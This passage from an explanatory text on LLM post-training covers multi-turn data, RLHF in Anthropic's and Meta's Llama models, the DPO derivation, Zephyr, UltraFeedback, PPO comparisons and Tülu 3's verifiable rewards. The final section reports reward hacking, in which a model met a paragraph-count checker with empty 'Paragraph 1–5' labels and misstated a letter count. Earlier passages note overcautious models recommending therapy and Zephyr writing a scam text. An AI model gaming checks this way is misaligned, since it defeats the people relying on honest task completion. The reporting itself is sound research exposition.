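Seven of the ten conversations were better overall with the new version, and three were about equal. The test was small, and replies within a conversation are not independent. The researchers also held and graded the conversations themselves, and the conversations could diverge after the opening prompt. Still, if the two versions were equally good, all seven differences would favor the same version only about once in 64 tries. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach conversation from scratch, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that the model had learned it in pretraining.

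In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on Olmo 3 7B, an open model trained mostly on single-turn data. They placed related exchanges before a question that made sense without them, and a judge model compared each model's reply with the one it gave to the question alone. A score of 50% would mean the earlier conversation did no harm. Olmo scored 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning, and training on a further 10,000 synthetic conversations raised this to 42.9%, slightly above GPT-4.1's 42.0%.

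GPT-4.1 wrote each user message in these synthetic conversations without reacting to the previous reply. The conversations could therefore teach a model little about interpreting a user's reactions, yet they removed more than half of the shortfall. Olmo seems mainly to have needed practice at answering well when a conversation came before the question. This practice also lowered its score on a test of general knowledge from 66.7 to 61.4. When Graf and colleagues put such conversations into the preference data instead, knowledge scores held steady.

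Multi-turn data does not always help. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) trained a small model to use software tools. The model scored 15.9 on multi-turn tasks when trained only on multi-turn examples and 20.2 when trained only on single-turn examples, though each figure comes from a single training run. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) reports consistent gains from adding multi-turn data suited to the task.

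Models fine-tuned on single-turn examples seem to leave unused a basic ability to keep track of a conversation and carry out the next request, and a little multi-turn data can bring it out. Every user message in the *TurnWise* test was complete in itself, so a model never had to notice missing information and ask for it. Bringing out that skill, such as asking the child's age before writing the bear story, may take more than 30 examples, or the model may have to be taught it separately.

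## How Llama 2-Chat and Llama 3 repeated preference training on dialogues

LIMA's 30 dialogues gave the model good replies to imitate, but no comparisons between better and worse ones. Anthropic had collected such comparisons inside conversations a year earlier, for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowd workers chatted with models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and asked for help with any text-only task. At each turn the worker saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Meta used the same format on a much larger scale for Llama 2-Chat in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024, and gathered new comparisons as its models improved.

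### What a label on one turn covers

Anthropic's reward model read the whole conversation but scored only the last reply, and as with InstructGPT, training covered only the policy's next reply. If u stands for the user's messages and a for the assistant's, the reward for the second reply is

r(u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂)

with everything before a₂ held fixed. The earlier messages are context, and training changes only the probability of a₂. A reward for the whole conversation would depend on how things stood after the last message, and it could also make a₁ more or less likely.

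These two kinds of reward can favor different replies. Suppose a worker asks for the story about the bear and the seal, and the model offers two replies, a story and a question about the child's age. The worker may well choose the story, because it is what they asked for. A worker who chooses the question can answer it and read the story that follows, but the interface has already recorded the choice. If that story is excellent, it wins a comparison against another story written with the same information, and the question gets no credit. Nobody finds out how the rejected reply would have worked out, because the conversation continues only from the chosen one.

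In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues make the same argument about clarifying questions in general and propose comparing whole conversations instead. Training on whole conversations also requires someone to play the user. Bai and colleagues expected to need a separate model for that and left it to future work.

The choice of which reply to continue from also limited what models could learn from Anthropic's data. To study harmful behavior, the researchers asked some workers to provoke the models and choose the *more* harmful reply, so these conversations got worse as they went on. After the first turn, the data contained few examples of a good response to a harmful request. Many early models became so cautious that they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Training on a larger share of ordinary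 requests partly fixed this, and Bai and colleagues advised others to have workers choose the better reply instead.

### Llama 2-Chat's comparisons and reward models

Meta started Llama 2-Chat with supervised fine-tuning. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that the model improved notably when they replaced millions of examples from outside datasets with fewer, better ones from their own contractors. They stopped collecting examples at 27,540. When they checked 180 of these by hand, they found that the fine-tuned model's replies were often as good as the human ones, so they moved more annotation effort to preference comparisons.

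Annotators wrote prompts, chose between replies from two versions of the model, and rated how much better the chosen reply was on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. This was more than eight times the number it counted in Anthropic's data.

Meta collected separate judgments of helpfulness and safety because a reply can be both helpful and unsafe, as with instructions for making a bomb. It then trained a separate reward model for each. The helpfulness model predicted 63.2% of annotators' choices about helpfulness, while the safety model predicted only 56.2%. In many of these choices, the two replies were close in quality. The helpfulness model was right on 80.7% of pairs in which annotators rated one reply significantly better, but on only 54.7% of pairs in which they rated the difference negligible.

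Reinforcement learning needs a single score, so Meta used a rule to choose between the two models' scores. It used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. In a test on safety data, the 0.15 threshold flagged 55% of unsafe replies, and 89% of the replies it flagged were unsafe.

InstructGPT's reward model learned which reply won but not by how much. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, was −log of the probability it gave to the labeler's choice. Touvron and colleagues added a margin, m:

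loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m)

Here σ converts a difference in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Meta tried two sets of margins. In the larger set, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". If the chosen reply leads by one point and the annotator saw a negligible difference, the loss is 0.31, and training changes the scores little. If the annotator thought the reply significantly better, the same lead gives a loss of 2.13, and training pushes the scores much further apart.

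The stronger version of the margin raised accuracy on pairs where one response was rated significantly better from 79.1% to 80.7%, but raised overall accuracy only from 62.5% to 62.9%. It also pushed scores toward two extremes, which may cause problems for reinforcement learning algorithms that are sensitive to how rewards are distributed. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after finding that it helped less as the data grew.

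### Rejection sampling, then PPO

Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model on these rewards. At first it used only rejection sampling, in which the latest model writes several replies to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the best one becomes an example for supervised fine-tuning. If four bear stories score 2, 5, 1 and 4, the model trains only on the story that scored 5. With more samples, the best score rises while the median stays the same, so the model can improve more by training on its best reply.

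After the fourth version, Meta also applied PPO (proximal policy optimization, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT) to the model produced by rejection sampling. PPO draws one reply per prompt and updates the model as it goes, whereas rejection sampling draws all the replies in a round from the same fixed model. Meta ran rejection sampling only on its largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on the selected replies.

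The third version of Llama 2-Chat learned only from the second version's replies, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems even as it improved overall. Meta then added the best replies from all earlier versions to the training data. Touvron and colleagues say this solved the problem but give no figures.

### Why old comparisons become less useful

A reward model learns from a comparison mainly about the kinds of replies being compared. An early pair might compare a story about a bear with a list of further writing assignments. Once the policy has stopped producing such lists, that pair is little help in judging which of two competent stories is better. The reward model must also score replies unlike those it was trained on, and it may score them wrongly. Because training favors the highest-scoring replies, it will favor any that the reward model overrates.

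Meta therefore collected comparisons of its latest models' replies before training each new version. As the models improved, annotators rated more pairs as nearly equal and fewer as clearly different. Anthropic, which updated its models roughly weekly for about five weeks, also found that better replies were harder to rank. Anthropic's final reward model correctly predicted 74% of choices between replies from the earliest models, 70% between replies selected by rejection sampling, and 67% between replies from models trained with reinforcement learning.

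The best evidence for collecting new comparisons is a controlled experiment by Bai and colleagues. They trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each, one using only comparisons of the earliest models' replies and the other using equal numbers from all three stages. Crowd workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Llama 2-Chat also improved over successive versions, but its data grew and its training methods changed, so those results do not isolate the effect of fresh comparisons.

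Lambert describes a typical contract for such data as six weeks of weekly deliveries, during which a team must be ready to train on each batch, or the data may become outdated. Demonstrations don't have this problem, because supervised fine-tuning starts from the base model and does not need a contrast between two replies.

Collecting new comparisons does not remove a mismatch between training and live use that is specific to conversations. Anthropic's policy was trained to add one reply to dialogues written by earlier models, but in live use it had to continue from its own earlier replies. The reward model overestimated how much workers would like later versions of the policy, and Bai and colleagues attributed a significant part of this error to the mismatch.

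### Ghost Attention

Early versions of Llama 2-Chat tended to forget an opening instruction, such as to answer briefly or play a historical figure, after a few turns. Touvron and colleagues dealt with this by changing the fine-tuning data, a method they called Ghost Attention:

1. Take an existing dialogue and choose an instruction that should apply throughout, such as "Act as Napoleon."
2. Attach the instruction to every user message, and have the latest chat model write a reply. With the reminder right in front of it, the model is likely to comply.
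3. Delete the instruction from every user message except the first.
4. Fine-tune the model on the new reply, ignoring the loss on all earlier turns. The assistant's earlier messages may not follow the instruction, so training on them could teach the wrong lesson.

The model learns to reply as if the user had repeated the instruction each time. Meta made the instructions by randomly combining hobbies, languages and public figures, and shortened half of them, for example to "Figure: Napoleon." Meta had Llama 2-Chat list the hobbies and figures so that the model would not have to play someone absent from its training data.

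To test the method, Meta's researchers gave the model a hobby or persona in the first message and later asked about it directly, with questions such as "What is your name?" People then checked the answers:

| Turn | Correct without Ghost Attention | Correct with Ghost Attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 100% |

These results cover only hobbies and public figures, which were also in the training data. Recalling a hobby when asked is also easier than following a rule that is not repeated. In a few examples, the model followed kinds of rules it had not trained on, such as always answering with a haiku. All the tested conversations fit within the model's limit of about 4,000 tokens. Ghost Attention also did not train the model to handle an instruction that changes partway through a conversation, such as when a user asks for a bedtime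 story and later wants it to suit a magazine instead. Touvron and colleagues suggested adding such data.

Meta's main human evaluation only partly tested conversation. On more than 4,000 prompts, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT 36% of the time and tied 31.5% of the time. Just over half of these prompts were multi-turn, but annotators had written those conversations in advance with ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat or both, and raters compared only the final replies. Llama 2-Chat's win rate showed no trend as conversations grew longer, but the test did not measure whether a model's own mistakes would accumulate. Touvron and colleagues suggested a more informative test, in which models would complete a task over several turns and raters would judge the whole experience.

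### What Llama 3 changed

Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 in six rounds, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each round began with new human comparisons of replies and new fine-tuning data. Meta trained a reward model, had the best available chat model write 10 to 30 replies to each prompt, and kept the reply that the reward model scored highest. It fine-tuned the pretrained model on these replies and other examples, then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The resulting models wrote replies for the next round.

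Meta trained Llama 3 without online reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes new replies during training and learns from their scores. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* says that the reward model "only filters". Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests.

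Meta trained the reward model on comparisons from every round, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO because their replies were closer to what the current policy would write. For both, Meta discarded pairs in which annotators saw only a small difference. Annotators could also improve the winning reply, either by editing it or by telling the model what to fix. The improved version then ranked above both originals.

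The researchers made two changes to DPO, which trains a model to make the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one. First, they excluded formatting tokens, such as the one that marks the end of a message, from the loss. Both replies contain these tokens, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once, and the researchers suspected that this made some replies stop abruptly or repeat their endings. Second, they added a small amount of ordinary supervised training on the chosen replies, because DPO can make a chosen reply less likely as long as the rejected one's probability falls further.

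The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model did not improve when trained on programming answers it had generated itself, and sometimes got worse. Meta then ran the generated programs, gave the model any error messages so it could revise them, and kept only dialogues whose final code passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision.

Meta asked annotators to write system prompts, which are instructions that apply to a whole conversation, and then chat with the models to see whether they kept following the prompts. In one example, the model plans meals for a family with three teenagers and two preschoolers. If the user doesn't choose between two and three days of meals, the model should plan for three, and it should ask for approval before writing a grocery list. The prompt specifies when the model should assume something and when it should ask, which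 a request alone usually doesn't.

Despite all these changes, conversations in the preference data did not get longer on average:

| Data | Average turns per dialogue |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic comparisons | 3.0 |
| Llama 2 comparisons | 3.9 |
| Llama 3 comparisons | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 supervised fine-tuning | 4.7 |

The Llama 3 comparisons averaged 4.1 turns for general English but 1.6 for reasoning and tool use. Meta split each dialogue into examples, each with the conversation so far and the competing replies to the latest message. Its supervised examples also paired a conversation with one final reply. Tool use can take several steps, but annotators still compared one message at a time. Llama 3 learned from longer contexts than InstructGPT did, but its annotators still did not judge how a whole conversation turned out.

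According to Interconnects, most leading developers have since replaced DPO with large-scale reinforcement learning, though Lambert reports that they still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. *Beyond Single-Turn* describes later versions of DPO that compare whole dialogues.

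## How Zephyr dropped reinforcement learning and human raters

Llama 3 used DPO but still needed a reward model to filter replies and annotators to compare them. Zephyr-7B, which the company Hugging Face had released the year before, used neither. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, trained a small open model on dialogues written by one OpenAI model and ratings given by another. A training run took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors. They could skip reinforcement learning because *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) had shown that the reinforcement learning problem behind InstructGPT can be rewritten as a supervised loss on pairs of replies.

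### From a reward to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the usual goal of high reward with a KL penalty. For a prompt x, the best policy π maximizes the average, over its own replies y, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here r is the reward and π_ref is the reference model, normally the one that comes out of supervised fine-tuning. The number β sets how much it costs to move away from the reference. If the reward is known, the problem has an exact solution:

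π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. With β = 0.1, an extra 0.1 of reward makes that factor about 2.7 times larger. Z(x) is the sum of the multiplied probabilities over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes them add up to 1 again. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

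r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the goal gives β log Z(x), which does not depend on the policy, minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. That divergence is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. This assumes the policy can assign any probabilities, which a real network can only approximate.

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it sums over every possible reply. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. If both replies answer the same prompt, both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels. If y_c is the chosen reply and y_r the rejected one, then

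P(y_c beats y_r) = σ( β log( π*(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ) − β log( π*(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ) )

This step assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a single hidden score for each reply. It therefore treats real differences in taste as noise.

Finally, DPO replaces the unknown π* with the policy being trained and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is −log of the probability above. This is the loss for training a reward model, except that β times a log-ratio replaces the reward model's score. The pairs must cover the relevant replies well for the lowest loss to identify the policy that reinforcement learning is meant to find. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the pairs come from the reference model, and suggest first fine-tuning that model on the chosen replies if the pairs come from elsewhere.

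Suppose that the chosen reply is the plain story in which the bear goes home, and the rejected one is the polished story in which he stays with the seal. After some training, their log-probabilities might be:

| Reply | Reference model | Policy | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen | −42 | −40 | +2 |
| Rejected | −43 | −45 | −2 |

The changes differ by 4, so with β = 0.1 the margin is 0.4. The predicted preference for the chosen story is σ(0.4), or 60%, and the loss is 0.51. Before training, the policy and the reference were identical, so the prediction was 50% and the loss 0.69.

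The next update raises the chosen story's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. Its strength is proportional to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong choice, here 40%, so pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order have a larger effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

DPO generates no text during training and does not need the extra network that PPO uses to estimate future reward. Lambert notes that a developer can also compute the reference model's log-probabilities before training and then remove that model from memory.

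### Zephyr stage by stage

Tunstall and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, an open base model. For supervised fine-tuning they used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million multi-turn dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model trained on all of them made capitalization errors and began its answers to even simple questions, such as how to clean a car, with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences". They then filtered the set down to about 200,000 dialogues.

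The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had scored four replies to each of about 64,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers used the reply with the highest average score as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Always using the lowest-scoring reply would have made the pairs easier and less varied.

Zephyr's developers tested the model on two benchmarks that use GPT-4 as the judge. In MT-Bench, the model answers questions, each with a fixed follow-up, and GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares the model's replies to 805 single-turn prompts with those of text-davinci-003.

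| Training applied to Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Fine-tuning on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| UltraChat, then fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback replies | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| UltraChat, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| UltraChat, then three passes of DPO (final Zephyr) | 7.34 | 90.6% |

A model trained with DPO alone never learned the chat format and kept generating markers for further turns after answering a question. Training the model to imitate the best replies lowered both benchmark scores, but training it to prefer them over worse replies raised both, so the rejected replies were useful. One pass of DPO improved AlpacaEval by only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error, but the gain after three passes was clear. By then the model ranked almost all its training pairs correctly, which is usually a sign of overfitting,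 yet its benchmark scores had kept rising.

Llama 2-Chat, which had ten times as many parameters as Zephyr and whose training used more than a million human comparisons, scored 6.86 on MT-Bench and 92.7% on AlpacaEval. Zephyr was much weaker than the leading commercial models at math and programming. Its training also left out safety, and when asked to write a scam text message, it wrote one and added a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes.

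### GPT-4 as the labeler

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 read the four replies together. It scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written standard for each score, and gave its reasons. This produced 340,025 comparison pairs, nearly three times as many as in Anthropic's public helpfulness data.

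AI feedback saves the work of recruiting, training and paying people to read hundreds of thousands of replies. It also let researchers without Meta's budget work on preference training. Human judgment still influenced Zephyr indirectly, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on human feedback. Like InstructGPT's labelers, GPT-4 judged single replies, not whole conversations.

To check GPT-4's ratings, Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with the students about as often as they agreed with one another. It matched a given student 59.7% of the time on average, while any two students agreed 55% to 58% of the time. Random choices would agree 33% of the time.

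Cui and colleagues also had GPT-4 and the students judge the same 266 comparisons between a chat model trained on UltraFeedback and other models. The chat model's average win rate was similar with both judges, at 67.3% for GPT-4 and 64.3% for the students, but their judgments differed widely on some sets of prompts. On one set, GPT-4 gave it a win rate of 57.1% and the students gave it 68.1%. On another, GPT-4 gave it 61.0% and the students gave it only 46.3%.

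Some of GPT-4's errors are systematic. Cui and colleagues warn that model judges can favor replies for their position, length or style. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. When they asked it only which summary was better, it chose DPO's over PPO's 47% of the time. When they also asked which was more concise, DPO came out ahead with 54%, closer to the 58% from human judges.

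Lambert adds that GPT-4 tends to favor text like its own. The chosen replies in such a dataset are therefore slightly more likely to come from an OpenAI model or one that writes like it, and DPO trains the new model toward that style. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, describe similar problems with model-written preference data for the open model Olmo 3. Models' replies identified them as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. The models also scored better on tests for made-up facts while seeming to make up more of them, which Geng and Lambert trace to a bias toward length.

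GPT-4 judged Zephyr's chat benchmarks, so they could not reveal habits Zephyr had picked up from GPT-4. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favors long replies that may be wrong and models trained on its own output. Zephyr's TruthfulQA score of 57.4, compared with 44.9 for Llama 2-Chat, may be inflated because Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback, whose prompts included every TruthfulQA question.

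Data rated by models can work better than data rated by people. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train the same 13-billion-parameter model separately on each of 14 preference datasets, then averaged its scores over six kinds of skill. The average was 56.8 before DPO, 61.0 with the model-rated UltraFeedback and 58.1 with the best human-rated set, Anthropic's. One set of votes from users of the website Chatbot Arena lowered it to 51.5, mainly because the safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1.

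Scoring separate qualities seems to have contributed more to UltraFeedback's lead than the choice of rater. In the AlpacaFarm collection, human judgments gave an average of 56.2 and GPT-4 judgments gave 56.9, although there were twice as many from GPT-4. HelpSteer, a human-rated set that scores qualities separately, reached 58.0 with 9,270 examples, while Anthropic's set had 158,530.

Ivison and colleagues removed the multi-turn conversations from the Chatbot Arena data because ordinary DPO requires the two responses being compared to share a prompt. Users had judged each pair of conversations as a whole, but the two conversations diverged after the first turn.

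### DPO against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that it did as well as PPO or better. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. For dialogue, the researchers tried a public PPO model but could not get it to outperform an untuned base model, so that comparison shows little about PPO at its best.

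Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected that others had tuned PPO poorly. They improved it by using large batches, rescaling the estimates of how much better a reply did than expected, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy. With these changes, PPO beat DPO in all their tests, from dialogue to competitive programming.

Ivison and colleagues ran the more tightly controlled comparison, in which DPO and PPO started from the same model and used the same labeled pairs. PPO used the pairs only to train its reward model.

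| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (rated by a model) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average. Changing the data could move DPO's average by more than 6 points. PPO's largest gain over DPO was 2.9 points in programming, but it scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Its 2.3-point gain in safety came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where DPO scored 67.3 and PPO scored 79.4. PPO models were also much more likely to work through math problems step by step.

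PPO can use a larger reward model and prompts without labels. Accuracy on a math benchmark rose from 46% to 62% when PPO used a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the benchmark's training set, but the larger reward model made little difference to most other skills. With Llama 3 8B as the base, DPO averaged 64.1, PPO averaged 64.9, and PPO with the larger reward model averaged 65.8. These gains required far more computation, though Ivison and colleagues did not measure how much.

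PPO's advantage may be larger when the reward is perfect. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) puts that advantage in the 2024 comparisons at about 1% on the same data and about 10% with a perfect reward. In his 2026 review of the evidence, Lambert puts DPO "a hair behind" reinforcement learning and considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data.

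Meta got the opposite result with Llama 3, perhaps partly because it collected new comparisons before each round. The academic tests used fixed data, and relying on fixed data is one of DPO's main disadvantages.

### What the loss overlooks

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the chosen reply becomes less likely. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen bear story goes from −42 to −44 and that of the rejected one from −43 to −49. The changes are −2 and −6, which again differ by 4, so the loss is again 0.51. But the model is now about seven times less likely to write the story that people chose. Lambert reports that chosen replies commonly become less likely in practice.

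The lost probability has to go to other replies, possibly ones nobody has judged. Xu and colleagues give a minimal example with three possible replies. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third, and the first beats the second in the only comparison. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever the second reply has zero probability, so a policy that gives the first 0.1 and the third 0.9 has the same loss as one that always gives the first.

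A real language model never gives a reply a probability of exactly zero, but the researchers saw a milder form of the problem in a small simulation. DPO raised the probability of one reply that no comparison covered from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO avoided this because it samples replies during training and applies the KL penalty to them, whereas DPO trains only on the replies in its dataset. PPO can still exploit errors in its reward model, but Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO could reach in this way also minimizes DPO's loss.

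Several variants of DPO, including Meta's version for Llama 3, try to keep training from lowering the probability of the chosen reply. Cal-DPO changes the optimization, and AlphaPO changes the shape of the reward. ORPO mainly trains the model to imitate the chosen reply, with a small penalty on the rejected one, and needs no reference model.

Other variants deal with overconfidence. If one reply always wins, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two replies widens, whatever the value of β. Conservative DPO assumes that some share of the labels is wrong. If that share is 10%, its loss is lowest when the predicted preference is 90%, and rises beyond that. IPO also targets a softer preference, but drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. Unlike ordinary DPO, ODPO and REBEL account for how much better the chosen reply is. SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens so that length matters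 less.

None of these changes to the loss addresses the fact that the preference pairs stay fixed during training. Zephyr learned from replies by 17 other models, so its data violated the assumption that the pairs come from the reference model. Even pairs sampled from the reference model become outdated as the policy changes. Xu and colleagues found that DPO improved when they reduced the mismatch between the model's replies and the data.

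*Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) notes that DPO can also train a model on pairs of replies that the model generates. Online DPO does this by sampling new replies from the current model during training and having them judged. A related method, D2PO, uses a reward model to label new pairs. Both methods are less simple than standard DPO because training again has to generate and score text.

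In a 2026 discussion on Interconnects, Lambert suggests that DPO helps most when a model has been fine-tuned on text from other models that differs a lot from its own. DPO can then fix small flaws left by the fine-tuning. Developers who fine-tune on text from their own models have fewer such flaws to fix, which may be why most leading recipes no longer include DPO. His guest, Finbarr Timbers, thinks some of the change is due to fashion rather than careful tests.

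## How Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 made the whole recipe public

Anyone could repeat Zephyr's training, but the larger recipes behind the leading models stayed private. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues report in *Tülu 3* (2024) that none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena had public post-training data in November 2024. Their team at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and released the data, the code and a copy of the model from each stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute did the same a year later with its own base models and also released their pretraining data.

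### Choosing prompts and removing test questions

Lambert and colleagues chose prompts for skills where open models lagged, such as mathematics, programming and following precise instructions. They took 100,000 real requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and added prompts from OpenAssistant, FLAN and other public datasets. They left out ShareGPT, a popular set of conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online, because those users had not agreed to their use for training.

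GPT-4o wrote prompts to fill the gaps. A model that gets the same request many times tends to repeat itself, so the researchers gave GPT-4o one of about 250,000 short descriptions of people with each request and asked for a problem suited to that person. These "persona" prompts make up 30% of the 939,344 prompts used for supervised fine-tuning.

Public training sets often contain benchmark questions. The Tülu 3 team searched for runs of eight tokens shared by a training prompt and a test question, and counted the question as leaked if the runs it shared with a single prompt covered more than half of it. Evol CodeAlpaca, a widely used programming dataset, overlapped with 70.7% of the questions in the HumanEval coding test. Deleting 3.5% of the dataset removed the overlap. A set of a million chatbot conversations overlapped with 46.5% of AlpacaEval, one of the two benchmarks behind Zephyr's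 results. Cleaning the data lowered Tülu 3's scores slightly. The search can still miss reworded questions, so the team also set aside a second group of benchmarks and did not look at those scores until the models were finished.

### What each stage of Tülu 3 added

LIMA's thousand examples would not have been enough here. Average scores kept rising as more fine-tuning data was added, up to the full set, although truthfulness fell. Each part of the data mostly affected the skill it was meant for. For example, leaving out the safety data cut the safety score from 93.1 to 74.7 but changed most other scores little.

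For DPO, Lambert and colleagues built 271,409 preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter one. They followed the UltraFeedback procedure, in which GPT-4o scored four replies to each prompt, but for some prompts one of the replies came from the fine-tuned Tülu model. Zephyr's data had no such replies, and including them raised the average score. The team also made about 20,000 pairs without a judge. GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to drop one of its constraints, and the team used a reply to the easier prompt as the rejected reply to the original.

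The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), used 29,946 prompts whose answers a program can check. The 8-billion-parameter model scored as follows after each stage:

| Benchmark | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR (final) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 12 | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH (competition math) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
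| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

DPO produced most of the improvement after fine-tuning, but it somewhat weakened safety and programming performance. RLVR added 0.4 points to the average and took 65 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 10 hours for DPO. It added nothing to the 70-billion-parameter model's average of 76.2. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, gained more. Its MATH score rose from 59.9 to 67.3 after 75 training steps on that benchmark's practice problems.

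The finished 8-billion-parameter model beat Meta's chat version of the same base model (average score 62.9) but not Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B (66.5).

The Tülu 3 report is unusually open about what failed. Online DPO, in which a reward model judges fresh replies, barely changed the GSM8K score and lowered the MATH score. Rejection sampling, which had worked for Meta, improved results too little to justify the compute, and the publicly available judges often couldn't pick the best reply. Persona-based preference pairs for math and programming didn't improve either skill. Making more pairs from the same prompts didn't help either, since training on 383,000 pairs worked about as well as training on 64,000.

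In an early comparison of algorithms, only a version of DPO that divides each log-probability by the reply's length improved on the fine-tuned model, raising the score from 55.7 to 57.3. Ordinary DPO scored 55.2 and PPO 55.5. The comparison was not quite fair, because the team tried six settings for the length-normalized version and only one or two for each of the other algorithms.

### Rewards that a program can check

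RLVR keeps the reinforcement learning of InstructGPT, including PPO and the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a checking program:

r(x, y) = 10 if the program accepts reply y to prompt x, and 0 otherwise

For a math problem, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For an instruction, it runs a function written for that type of constraint. Suppose the prompt for the bear story adds "answer in exactly three paragraphs". The program splits the reply at the blank lines and counts the paragraphs. The reply earns 10 if there are three and 0 otherwise. The program doesn't check whether the story is good or follows the rest of the prompt, so three paragraphs of gibberish would also earn 10.

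Tülu 3's training produced real cases of this. One prompt asked for the length of a pen, in five paragraphs with a divider between them. The model wrote "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on through "Paragraph 5", and said nothing about the pen. Another prompt asked for the same measurement in a reply containing the letter e 14 times. The model estimated 15 centimeters and added that the letter appeared 14 times. It appears 15 times, an error that a program catches at once but a labeler would probably miss. Both replies came from training with the strongest KL penalty in the team's main experiments. With a penalty one tenth as strong, replies to such prompts stopped making sense.

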